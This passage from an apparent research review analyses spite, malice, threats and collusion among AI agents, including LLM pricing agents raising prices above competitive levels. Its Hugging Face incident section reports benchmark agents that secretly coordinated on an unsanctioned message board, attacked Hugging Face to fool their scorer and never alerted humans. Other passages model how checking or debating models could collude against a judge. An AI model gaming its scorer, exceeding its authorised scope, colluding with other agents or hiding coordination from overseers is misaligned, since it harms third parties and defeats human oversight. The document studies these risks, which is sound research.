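Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, also find that spiteful agents bid above their values in second-price auctions. They argue that spite explains anomalies in laboratory auctions better than the leading alternatives. *Spite vs. Risk* tested one alternative, risk aversion, in an experiment with people. Spite was the more convincing explanation in second-price auctions where losers also pay, and participants' bids were consistent with a separate measure of their spite. These results concern people, but they show that the baseline can be wrong about ordinary bidders who have no interest in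 disrupting the auction.

Behaviour that looks spiteful in one auction may be self-interested over several. Brandt and colleagues mention closed markets, where a competitor's loss is likely to bring future gains. Suppose both agents in the opening example have a budget of 10, and a second item, worth 8 to each, is sold next. If the first winner paid 6, it has 4 left, and its rival can buy the second item for 4. If it paid 9.9, the rival needs to pay only 0.1. The rival therefore raises its own later profit from 4 to 7.9 by bidding 9.9 in the first auction. An analyst who assumes self-interested agents can predict this bid, but only by including both auctions in the game.

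### Malicious agents in a selfish population

A malicious agent aims to harm the others even when this leaves it worse off. Computer scientists often call such agents Byzantine, and some protocols keep a system working as long as not too many agents are Byzantine. Without such a protocol, the damage depends on how much the selfish agents rely on one another.

Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer study this in *When Selfish Meets Evil* with a game about computer viruses. Computers form a grid, and each owner decides whether to install antivirus software at a cost of 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer connected to it. Infection costs L, which is more than 1.

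Suppose there are 100 computers and L is 10. An owner in an unprotected cluster of 9 computers has a 9% chance of infection and an expected loss of 0.9, so it doesn't install the software and saves the cost. If an owner whose computer lies between four such clusters also left its computer unprotected, the clusters would merge into one of 37 computers. That owner's expected loss would be 3.7, so it installs the software. If this owner is malicious and only pretends to have installed it, the other 36 owners each face an expected loss of 3.7 instead of 0.9, and their combined expected loss rises from 32.4 to 133.2.

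The price of malice measures this effect. It divides the worst-case ratio with malicious agents present by the price of anarchy, counting only the costs of the selfish agents. In Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, each agent is malicious with some probability and the others know only that probability. With linear delays and the same probability for everyone, he bounds the worst-case ratio of the selfish agents' average delay to the lowest possible average without malice:

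| Expected number of malicious agents | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | Between 3 and 4 |
| 5 | Between 7 and 9 |

The price of malice grows roughly in proportion to the expected number of malicious agents. A larger population doesn't reduce the harm in the worst case, because a malicious agent may be able to use many resources at once.

In one setting, malicious agents are no worse than selfish ones. Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009), in *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*, consider parallel links with linear delays, where a malicious player controls part of the traffic and a planner directs the rest. They prove that the malicious player can do no more harm than by sending its traffic where selfish agents would send theirs.

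Suppose, for instance, that the malicious player controls 20% of the drivers on Pigou's two roads. It sends them all down the narrow road, which self-interested drivers would also choose. The planner splits its own drivers evenly between the roads, and they average 48 minutes instead of the 45 they would average under the best plan for everyone.

The result holds for harm to a planner's traffic and does not extend to general networks. If one extra path runs through every link, the malicious player can send all its traffic along that path and slow everyone down. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the damage then grows in proportion to the number of links. No selfish agent would take that path, so a calculation based on selfish behaviour does not account for this damage.

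Malicious agents also make outcomes harder to predict. A malicious agent seeks out the selfish agents, who try to avoid it, so the game may have no equilibrium in which every agent settles on one plan. Gairing proves that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for all large games.

### The windfall of malice

Selfish agents who expect malice sometimes choose better plans, which can improve the system. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou call this the windfall of malice in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*. Gairing gives an example that uses the same game as the three agents and six databases above.

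Without malice, each of the three agents waits 2 units of time if they all follow their short plans and 5 if they all follow their long ones. If one agent switched from its long plan to its short plan while the others kept their long plans, it would still wait 5.

Now give each agent a 5% chance of being malicious. A malicious agent consults all six databases, because that delays the others most. Suppose the agents still intend to follow their long plans when they are selfish. Agent 1 can work out its expected wait from each plan:

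- On the long plan, it expects to wait 5.2.
- On the short plan, it expects to wait 5.05.

The short plan is better because a malicious agent adds to the wait at every database, and the short plan uses fewer databases. The same reasoning applies to the other agents, so the only equilibrium left is for all selfish agents to follow their short plans. Each then expects to wait 2.2 instead of 5. If the probability of malice is p, the expected wait is 2 + 4p, which stays below 5 until p reaches 75%.

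The improvement is relative to the worst equilibrium. Without malice, the short plans were also an equilibrium, with a wait of 2, so malice makes the best outcome slightly worse. The agents were at first indifferent between the plans, so a small risk was enough to change their behaviour. If switching alone had made them worse off, p would have had to be higher. A designer could get the full benefit without malice by recommending the short plans to everyone.

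The games that Babaioff and colleagues study have very many small agents, and all selfish equilibria have the same total delay, so the windfall cannot come from escaping a bad equilibrium. *Fear in Mediation* examines whether a mediator, who recommends an action to each agent, could produce such a windfall without real malice. In these congestion games it cannot, because no mediator can improve on the best equilibrium.

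A designer therefore can't find the worst case just by assuming the most hostile agents possible. In the database game, the guarantee is better with a small risk of malice than with no risk, and worse with a very large risk.

### Threats by self-interested agents

Even an agent without spite may commit itself to harming another agent to get something from it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment is credible if others believe the agent will follow through.

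In the data swap with sabotage from the first section, an agent can defect and also give up 1 to destroy 10 of the other agent's payoff. Suppose agent A can commit itself before B moves, and announces that it will sabotage B unless B sends a good copy. A will send junk in either case. If B gives in, A gets 5 and B gets 0. If B refuses and sends junk too, A carries out the threat, leaving A with 0 and B with −9. Without the threat, both would send junk and get 1 each.

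If B believes the threat, it should give in, and no sabotage happens. But B might doubt that A is committed, have a policy of never giving in, or fail to read the message. A self-interested A will make the threat as long as it thinks B will refuse less than 80% of the time, since at 80% its average payoff is 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as without the threat. If B refuses half the time, A's average payoff is 2.5 and B's is −4.5. Their total is −2, compared with 2 when neither can make threats. A has no wish to harm B and gains nothing from the sabotage itself.

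If A is spiteful, with a regard weight below −0.1, it would sabotage B without any commitment, so B has every reason to believe the threat. But A would also sabotage B after B gave in. B would get −10 by giving in and −9 by refusing, so it has no reason to give in unless A can commit to not sabotaging it afterward. Hammond and colleagues similarly note that ransomware is more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

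B's best defence also depends on A's motive. If a self-interested A knows that B never gives in, it gets 0 from making the threat and 1 from not making it, so it won't make the threat. Never giving in doesn't stop an A that values the harm for its own sake. Against that A, B can only act to limit the damage, as in maximin play.

Refusing to give in is risky when both sides can commit. If A commits to its demand and B commits to refusing before either learns the other's choice, the sabotage goes ahead. Hammond and colleagues warn of such "commitment races", and of agents that carry out threats by mistake. They cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer order one. Because the system was automatic, the deterrent was credible, but there was little chance of stopping a launch once triggered. They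 add that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to have AI agents carry them out.

The self-interest baseline can cover threats, but only if the analyst includes the ability to make commitments and the possibility that the other side refuses. A one-off game in which everyone moves at the same time leaves out both.

### Why spite makes conflict harder to avoid

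There is a good argument that capable AI agents would usually avoid costly conflict. Fighting destroys value, so some settlement should leave both sides better off. Hammond and colleagues describe uncertainty about the other side and the inability to commit to peaceful agreements as two widely recognised causes of conflict. AI agents may be able to reduce both by making new kinds of commitments or letting others inspect how they work.

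This argument assumes that a settlement acceptable to both sides exists. Suppose two agents dispute a resource worth 10. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting all of it, and each loses 2 in the fighting, so each expects 3. The divisions that both prefer to fighting, or like at least as much, depend on how spiteful they are:

| Regard weight of both agents | Shares the first agent could receive |
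|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 |
| −0.5 | About 4.3 to 5.7 |
| −1 | 5 only |
| Below −1 | None |

Even moderate spite narrows the range of divisions that both agents would prefer to fighting, which leaves less room for error when they don't know each other's limits. Below −1, no such division exists, so better information and stronger commitments no longer help.

### Where spite could come from in training

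Hammond and colleagues suggest that competition could produce spiteful AI agents, much as evolution may have favoured humans who were aggressive and spiteful towards outsiders. They are particularly concerned about developers selecting agents for their performance relative to other agents.

The arithmetic supports this concern for small groups. If a developer rewards each of n agents for its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others, each agent has a regard weight of −1/(n − 1) during training. With two agents, the weight is −1. An agent in the data swap whose partner defects would then score 0 for defecting and 9 for sabotage, so training would reinforce sabotage. With 101 agents, the weight is only −0.01, and sabotage no longer scores higher than defecting. It would take experiments to find out whether an agent trained in a small group would keep choosing sabotage once it was rewarded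 only for its own payoff.

Human data could also make agents willing to harm others. Hammond and colleagues mention vengefulness and the "fixed-pie error", the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. An agent with that belief could act spitefully without any spiteful preference, because it would expect to gain from whatever hurt its rival. But developers may not want to remove all willingness to harm, because punishing defectors can sustain cooperation. Hammond and colleagues see vengefulness as a problem because vengeful agents tend to punish more than necessary.

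There are also reasons to expect little spite. Training that rewards an agent for its own payoff should discourage it from giving up any of that payoff to harm others. In large groups, harming one rival does little to improve an agent's relative position. Developers also train current models to be helpful and harmless, and few customers would want an agent that spends their money on harming strangers.

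For these reasons, ordinary training seems unlikely to accidentally produce agents that deliberately harm others even when it hurts themselves. The reasons are weaker when an agent can harm others without hurting itself. An agent that has learned that its rival always bids 10 loses nothing by bidding 9.9, so rewarding it for its own profit will not teach it to stop. The argument about harmlessness training also depends on future developers continuing to use it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* says that the motives of today's models probably reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes.

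### Evidence from current models

The experiments cited by Hammond and colleagues offer only weak evidence about spite. Hammond and colleagues report that repeated play and self-critique made language models bargain more aggressively (Fu et al., 2023). Campedelli and colleagues (2024) found that assigning roles to models could lead to coercion or manipulation even without instructions to do so. In a military simulation by Rivera and colleagues (2024), all five models tested escalated conflicts to some degree, even when peaceful options were available.

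None of these findings distinguishes spite from self-interest. Hard bargaining can win a better deal, coercion can extract a concession, and a country may build up its forces because it fears attack. To identify spite, an experiment would have to show an agent giving up something to harm another when it could expect nothing in return. The models in these studies are also several generations old.

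The Cooperative AI Foundation lists spite and the ability to coerce among the properties researchers should test for. It also warns against drawing conclusions from simple games, because models respond strongly to wording, may recognise that they are being tested, and often don't pursue goals consistently. For example, a model might harm its partner because it misunderstood the payoffs, or never do so because it didn't notice that it could.

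## When agents cooperate at the expense of outsiders

Spiteful agents struggle to cooperate, which hurts them but sometimes benefits outsiders. Some systems depend on rivalry between agents. For example, buyers get low prices only if sellers compete. In AI safety, some designs have two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, or have one model check another's work for mistakes and rule-breaking. These systems protect someone outside the group of agents, but only as long as one agent gains by beating or exposing another.

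Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms a party outside their group. When a design relies on agents competing, it may be optimistic to assume that they are self-interested, because agents that care about each other have less reason to compete. But self-interested agents can also collude if they interact repeatedly and each expects to end up worse off if it betrays the others.

### A price-setting duopoly

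Suppose two sellers offer the same software licence, and each licence costs the seller 4 to supply. Each month, 100 buyers want one licence each and will pay up to 10. The sellers set their prices at the same time. The seller with the lower price gets all the buyers, and if the prices are equal, each seller gets half.

If the sellers meet only once, they undercut each other until the price is 4. Buyers then pay 600 less in total than the licences are worth to them. If both sellers charge 10 instead, buyers gain nothing and each seller earns 300.

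Now suppose the sellers meet every month. Each charges 10 until somebody undercuts, and after that both charge 4 for ever. The discount factor δ is how much a seller values profit next month relative to the same profit this month. A seller that undercuts by a cent earns almost 600 once and nothing afterwards. If it keeps to the high price, it earns 300 a month and so does its rival, which a seller with regard weight α values at 300 + 300α. It therefore has no reason to undercut if

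(300 + 300α)/(1 − δ) ≥ 600, or equivalently δ ≥ (1 − α)/2.

With n sellers, the condition becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)(1 − α)/n, because each seller has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting.

| Regard weight of all sellers | Lowest δ for collusion, two sellers | Lowest δ for collusion, four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | Collusion never holds |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
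| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers lose 600 a month whenever the sellers collude, whatever weight α each seller gives the other's profit. At α = 1, the sellers don't need a threat to sustain collusion, because undercutting only moves profit from one to the other. At any lower weight, the price in a single round is still 4, so an analyst who looked at only one round would conclude that the sellers' regard for each other makes no difference to buyers.

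A single considerate seller can make collusion easier. Suppose one seller values the other's profit half as much as its own (a regard weight of 0.5), the other seller is self-interested, and they can divide the buyers unevenly. The self-interested seller has more reason to undercut, so it needs a larger share. If it gets two thirds of the buyers, both sellers keep to the high price at a discount factor (δ) of 1/3, whereas two self-interested sellers would need 1/2.

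Agents' regard for each other matters most when they are unlikely to meet again. The discount factor also reflects the chance of another round. If a platform reshuffles its sellers and each pair has only a 30% chance of meeting again, self-interested sellers compete, but sellers at α = 0.5 can still collude. By contrast, two sellers that reprice every day and discount profits at 5% a year have a discount factor above 0.999, so they can collude without caring about each other. The self-interest baseline is then valid for buyers, provided the analyst uses the worst equilibrium of the repeated game, which already leaves buyers with nothing.

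The sellers may also differ in patience. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that this makes high prices harder to sustain, because the less patient seller has more to gain by undercutting. In the duopoly, a self-interested seller with a discount factor of δ = 0.4 would undercut if the buyers were split evenly. It would collude if it got 60% of the buyers, but the other seller would then need a discount factor of at least 0.6 to accept the remaining 40%.

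### Models that judge or check each other

Debate between models can still work when each model cares somewhat about the other's reward. If the judge gives the winner 1 and the loser −1, the game is zero-sum, so a model with a regard weight below 1, meaning that it values the other's reward less than its own, still has a reason to point out the other's false claim.

Two purely self-interested models may cooperate against a judge if they both benefit from the same verdict. Suppose each gains 3 if the judge accepts a particular false answer. The model that should expose the answer gets 1 for doing so. If it keeps quiet, it gets −1 for losing but gains 3 from the verdict, for a total of 2, so it keeps quiet. The designer's mistake here is to assume that the models care only about the score the judge gives them.

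Checking is easier to undermine when models care about each other's payoffs. Suppose a model earns 1 for reporting a genuine fault in another model's work, and the other model loses 10 as a result. A self-interested checker reports the fault, but a checker that gives the other model's payoff more than 0.1 times the weight of its own doesn't, because the other's loss then outweighs its reward.

If the two models check each other every round, self-interested ones may stop reporting as well. Each could earn 1 now by reporting the other, but if both then reported in every later round, each would lose 9 per round. Assuming there is always a fault to find and each model learns when the other has reported it, they can sustain silence if δ is at least 0.1. In both cases the threshold is the reward for reporting divided by the penalty for being caught. A small reward and a harsh penalty therefore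 make collusion easier, while a reward as large as the penalty makes the game zero-sum and raises both thresholds to 1.

### Pricing algorithms before language models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews evidence that pricing software can learn to collude. In the best-known result, Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that two Q-learning programs in a simulated market reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins in German petrol retailing rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Other researchers dispute whether the programs in simulations coordinate, since prices can also stay high because the programs haven't tried enough alternatives.

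Many learning programs end up competing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* pairs seven standard learning algorithms in a market like the duopoly above for 10 million rounds. Of the 21 pairings that did not involve the UCB algorithm, 20 ended near the competitive price. Two copies of UCB stayed close to the highest price allowed. Pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 rounds to start competing, and until then buyers could be paying more than the competitive price.

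Low regret limits the damage self-interested agents do to one another in congestion games, but it does not protect the buyers here, because sellers can have low regret while prices stay high. Prices must fall close to cost if both sellers have no swap regret, a stricter standard under which neither could have gained by replacing every use of one price with a different price.

### Language-model sellers

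*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues claim to have run the first experiments on whether language-model sellers collude without being told to. According to Lee, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and apparently harmless changes to the instructions' wording affected how much more they charged.

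The way a company deploys its model can matter as much. *How language model agents reshape price competition* compares two set-ups in the same winner-takes-all market:

- In the first, each agent chose a price every round after seeing the full recent history, including its rival's prices. Buyers kept 15% of the available surplus.
- In the second, each agent saw only a summary of its own results and chose a probability for each price, which it revised every 25 or 50 rounds. Buyers kept 95%.

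The researchers ran the first set-up 5 times for 300 rounds and each version of the second 10 times for 2,000 rounds. In a separate market with differentiated products, they changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the price increase, while changing how the agent expressed its price made little difference.

Hiding prices doesn't always help buyers, though. In one 300-round run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. It earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds, and prices cycled well above the competitive level. Because this was a single run, it shows that this outcome is possible but not how often it happens.

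The high-price agents' notes are consistent with collusion out of self-interest. In them, the agents often reasoned that undercutting would raise profits now but lead the rival to lower its prices later. The researchers caution that such notes may not reveal what produced a decision. They also don't claim that the agents reached an equilibrium, because they did not test whether an agent could have earned more by behaving differently.

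Lee studied how competing firms set prices when they use different models. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds in each run, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. All four models were their providers' cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. They were told to maximise cumulative profit and could not communicate. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05. The second column of the table shows profit on a scale from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (the highest joint profit).

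| Sellers | Average share of the possible gain from collusion | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT row shows why the outcome measure has to match the party being protected. Those sellers earned less than competitive profits on average, mostly because they charged more than the joint-profit price, which a well-run cartel would set, and drove customers away. Their low profits therefore don't show that buyers were unharmed.

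Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers either. The index averaged 31% across all mixed markets and 40% where all sellers used the same model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee reports that the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, but this result is not significant at the 5% level after correcting for the seven mixed markets tested.

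In mixed markets, Gemini raised prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with them. It always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and tended to settle at the highest price. Its rivals priced slightly below it and took more of the customers. This resembles the uneven split in the duopoly, where a seller less willing to hold back gets the larger share.

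The threat of retaliation only partly explains these prices. After round 30, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. If three sellers charge the joint-profit price and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth earns 0.34 instead of 0.20, so a self-interested seller that knew how rarely its rivals retaliated should have undercut them. Perhaps the sellers expected more retaliation than they would have met. They might also have valued each other's profits, but the three rivals would lose 0.12 each, so a seller would need a regard weight of about 0.39 to turn down this cut for their sake, and a higher one to turn down smaller cuts.

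A simpler explanation is that the agents stopped experimenting. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. All of the sellers would have earned more by lowering their prices together, so neither self-interest nor regard for the other sellers explains why they stayed there. High prices are therefore not evidence that sellers care about one another, though buyers pay those prices either way.

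Sellers can also harm buyers without agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites experiments in which language-model firms with persistent memory divided a market by specialising in different products. It also cites work on collusion between parties that don't compete with each other, in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

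In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

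The agents had a common interest from the start. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. Agents assigned those programs still wanted a passing score, and a general method of fooling the automated scorer would have worked for all of them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. They misjudged how strict it was, and the investigators believe the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

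Most agents seem to have joined the attack because they expected something useful from it. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was cited by 97 agents, and 89 cited getting task solutions or other agents' records. Another 25 cited an assignment from another agent, though these groups overlap. Only 21 cited helping peers or the group.

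Self-interest makes it harder to explain what some agents did for the group. Many shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of free-riding. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs or make their tasks impossible to complete, so that the others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even very long-running agents of similar ability could not have achieved alone, often because of these volunteers. An assessment that assumed agents would never risk their own tasks for others would therefore have underestimated the danger for OpenAI and Hugging Face.

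The incident is also relevant to designs in which models check each other. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human to what the others were doing, and none did. Agents sometimes restrained each other. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a data set, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. But most agents that noticed the attack was out of scope carried on.

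### Why some agents risked their own tasks

Wijk and colleagues describe the agents as generally inclined to help "peers". Several agents wrote that an action would help others but not themselves, and one called its contribution altruistic. On this reading, the agents had positive regard weights towards each other and little or no concern for the companies they harmed.

Another possibility is that the agents expected help in return. A reader commenting on *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an essay on the incident, suggests that they followed a principle of mutual favours. This is the repeated-game route to collusion, and it could explain why an agent with days left to run would share a discovery. It can't explain why an agent would end its own run to help, because that agent has no later rounds in which to be helped, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 in the duopoly.

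But many of the volunteers had little to lose. Some believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did, and others had almost used up their budgets. One agent had a very large budget left and worried about giving it up. After others pressed it to go ahead, it reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero" and agreed.

An agent in that position would need only a small regard weight to volunteer. Suppose an agent that runs an experiment gives up its own chance of passing but raises the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, which adds three passes on average. An agent with a 50% chance of passing needs a regard weight of about 0.17 to volunteer. One with a 2% chance needs less than 0.01, and one with no chance loses nothing. Some agents may therefore have cared slightly about the others, but the sacrifices don't show that any agent cared a lot. One agent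 that had proposed a kind of experiment withdrew shortly before its turn because it still thought it could pass and judged the risk to its own task too high.

The agents may also have seen themselves as parts of a group. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* notes that some of them called the group a "swarm", and cites research by Douglas and colleagues showing that a language model's idea of what it is can shift with context and affect its behaviour. If an agent counts every member of the group as itself, it maximises "its own" payoff by maximising the group's total, exactly as it would with a regard weight of 1. The self-interest baseline therefore offers no protection unless the analyst specifies what counts as one agent.

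In the online discussion that followed the report, one commentator argued that purely selfish agents could have reasons to sacrifice themselves. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of passing, and one of them can give up its chance to raise the chances of the other 99 to 30%. If a lottery decides which agent gives up its chance, each agent's chance before the draw rises from 10% to 29.7%. A self-interested agent would therefore agree to the lottery if the agreement were binding.

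Once the lottery has chosen an agent, though, that agent does better by backing out. Critics replied that the agents had no way to bind themselves and no reason to expect further rounds. The commentator had suggested that reinforcement learning would favour agents that act as if they had bound themselves. The critics objected that many common training methods, if they settle at all, settle on actions that are best for each agent given what the others do, and so would teach the chosen agent to back out. The commentator accepted much of this, dropped the claim that self-sacrifice was a straightforward prediction, and called it puzzling.

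Training could produce self-sacrifice more directly if developers reward each agent for the group's total score. That gives every agent a regard weight of 1 during training, and agents might keep acting this way when they later work on separate tasks. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. But the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it is still unclear whether such training explains the sacrifices.

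A few agents on the board handed out hundreds of assignments and recruited volunteers, and the investigators note that other agents may have taken these requests as instructions. Agents acting out of regard for others should volunteer more readily when the benefit to others is larger, whereas for agents acting out of obedience, the size of the benefit should matter less than who asks and how firmly. The transcripts contain examples of both.

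The report's limits make it hard to choose among these explanations. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the internal model themselves. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and they did not have time to check its classification of motives closely. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. However, they saw a transcript from June in which an agent discovered an earlier message board, and OpenAI has said that agents had been using such boards in training since May. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it allowed them to publish only thirty of the agents' thoughts in the original wording,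 so they had to paraphrase many others.

The main set of transcripts also covers only agents that interacted with the message board, out of tens of thousands OpenAI launched, so researchers can't use it to estimate what share of agents would help others, given the chance, even when doing so hurt their own prospects. To find out, they would need controlled experiments that separately vary an agent's own prospects, the benefit to others and the source of the request.

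## Finding out whether AI agents are self-interested

An agent that cooperates may care about the others, expect something in return, follow a fixed rule or misunderstand the game. Only in the first case does it give positive weight to the others' payoffs, and counting how often it cooperates doesn't show which case applies. A purely self-interested agent may cooperate in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An analyst deciding which motives to allow for in a worst-case calculation therefore needs a test that can distinguish them.

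### A measuring procedure

1. Compute the self-interested best response, and choose situations in which an agent with other motives would act differently. In a single data swap (the prisoner's dilemma from the first section), a self-interested agent always defects, so cooperation needs another explanation.
2. Vary the stakes. Against a partner that cooperates, an agent with regard weight α values cooperating at 3 + 3α. If it cooperates when defecting would pay 4 but not when defecting would pay 5, α lies between 1/3 and 2/3. At least one case should be a situation in which cooperating helps nobody.
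3. Pair the agent with scripted partners that follow a fixed rule. If the agent knows the rule, a wrong guess about how the partner will react can't explain what it does.
4. Change what the agent hears about its partner while the partner stays the same, and then change the partner while the description stays the same.
5. Check whether one regard weight fits all the results and predicts behaviour in a new task. If none does, bounds calculated from regard weights may not apply to the agent.

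### Contributions that help nobody

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied the first three steps to five models. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally. If the pool reaches the target, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

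Suppose the other five players pay their shares. For a player with regard weight α, paying its own share is worth 20 + 100α and paying nothing is worth (1 − p)(40 + 100α), so the player should pay if p is at least 1/(2 + 5α). That threshold is 50% for a self-interested player (α = 0), 22% at α = 0.5 and 14% at α = 1. If the risk p is zero, a player should not pay, whatever its regard weight, because the contribution costs it money and benefits nobody.

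The table shows the average total each player paid when all six were copies of the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt said that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
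| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, every model except Grok paid about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and Grok paid much more. All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna paid about as much at zero risk as at other levels, which fits neither self-interest nor altruism that responds to others' needs. The original prompt said the group "must" reach the target, but more neutral wording made little difference at zero risk. Stating a selfish goal made a large difference for Claude, Gemini and Qwen. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying a full share at high risk.

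A player that strongly dislikes risk might pay its share when the risk is 10%, but not when it is zero. Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the results either. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified the strategy with the higher expected payoff, and they changed their answers as the risk changed, but they hardly changed their payments.

Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners and found its best response by checking every possible sequence of ten moves. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, all of them games where the best response was to pay an equal share. When the partners never paid anything, the target was out of reach, but every model still contributed. The models weren't told that their partners were scripted, so early payments could have been tests of how the partners would react. But Qwen and Grok each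 paid another 11 to 12 units on average after the target had become impossible to reach. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

Qwen often skipped its last payment, but it seems to have been reacting to the round number rather than acting out of spite. When its five partners each paid 2 units per round, Qwen also paid 2 for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the tenth, so the group missed the target by a single payment. At a 90% risk, this cuts Qwen's own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2 and each partner's from 20 to 2. An agent with a regard weight below about −0.2 would do the same, so this result alone could easily be mistaken for spite. However, Qwen skipped its last payment just as often when the others' payments were enough without it.

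These results show that groups of agents can do worse than the self-interest baseline predicts without being hostile. In the worst equilibrium among self-interested players, nobody pays, which leaves each player with 12 units on average when the risk is 70%. At that risk, Grok's groups reached the target, but their players kept only about 5 units each. Huynh and colleagues report that Qwen's and Grok's groups earned less than this worst equilibrium in most games over a range of risks above 50%.

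Testing a model only with copies of itself can also mislead. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in 11 of 30 games. Huynh and colleagues ran just ten games per condition, with one fairly cheap model from each developer, so their figures describe only these models in this game.

### Whether one regard weight fits

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) carried out the fifth step in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen sets of one-off choices, such as how to divide money between themselves and someone else. The same models then played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they knew.

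The researchers estimated how much weight each model put on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how far ahead it planned, how often it repeated its last move and how often it chose at random. Without these extra estimates, an agent that fails to plan ahead could look selfish.

In the one-off choices, all three models weighed their own and the other party's payoffs about equally, which corresponds to α = 1. In the games, their α was close to 0. Estimates from the one-off choices therefore predicted that the models would earn less in the final round than they did. Estimates from one game did help predict behaviour in the others, so an α near 0 may describe these models reasonably well in games of this kind. The scale for α started at 0, so spite could appear only indirectly, as a preference for unequal payoffs.

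Instructions moved the estimates across almost the whole scale. Models put about 5% of the weight on their partner's payoff when prompted to value only their own, and about 93% when prompted to value only the partner's. A regard weight measured without such instructions is therefore a poor predictor of the same model's weight once a customer has told it what to value.

### Models told to maximise their own points

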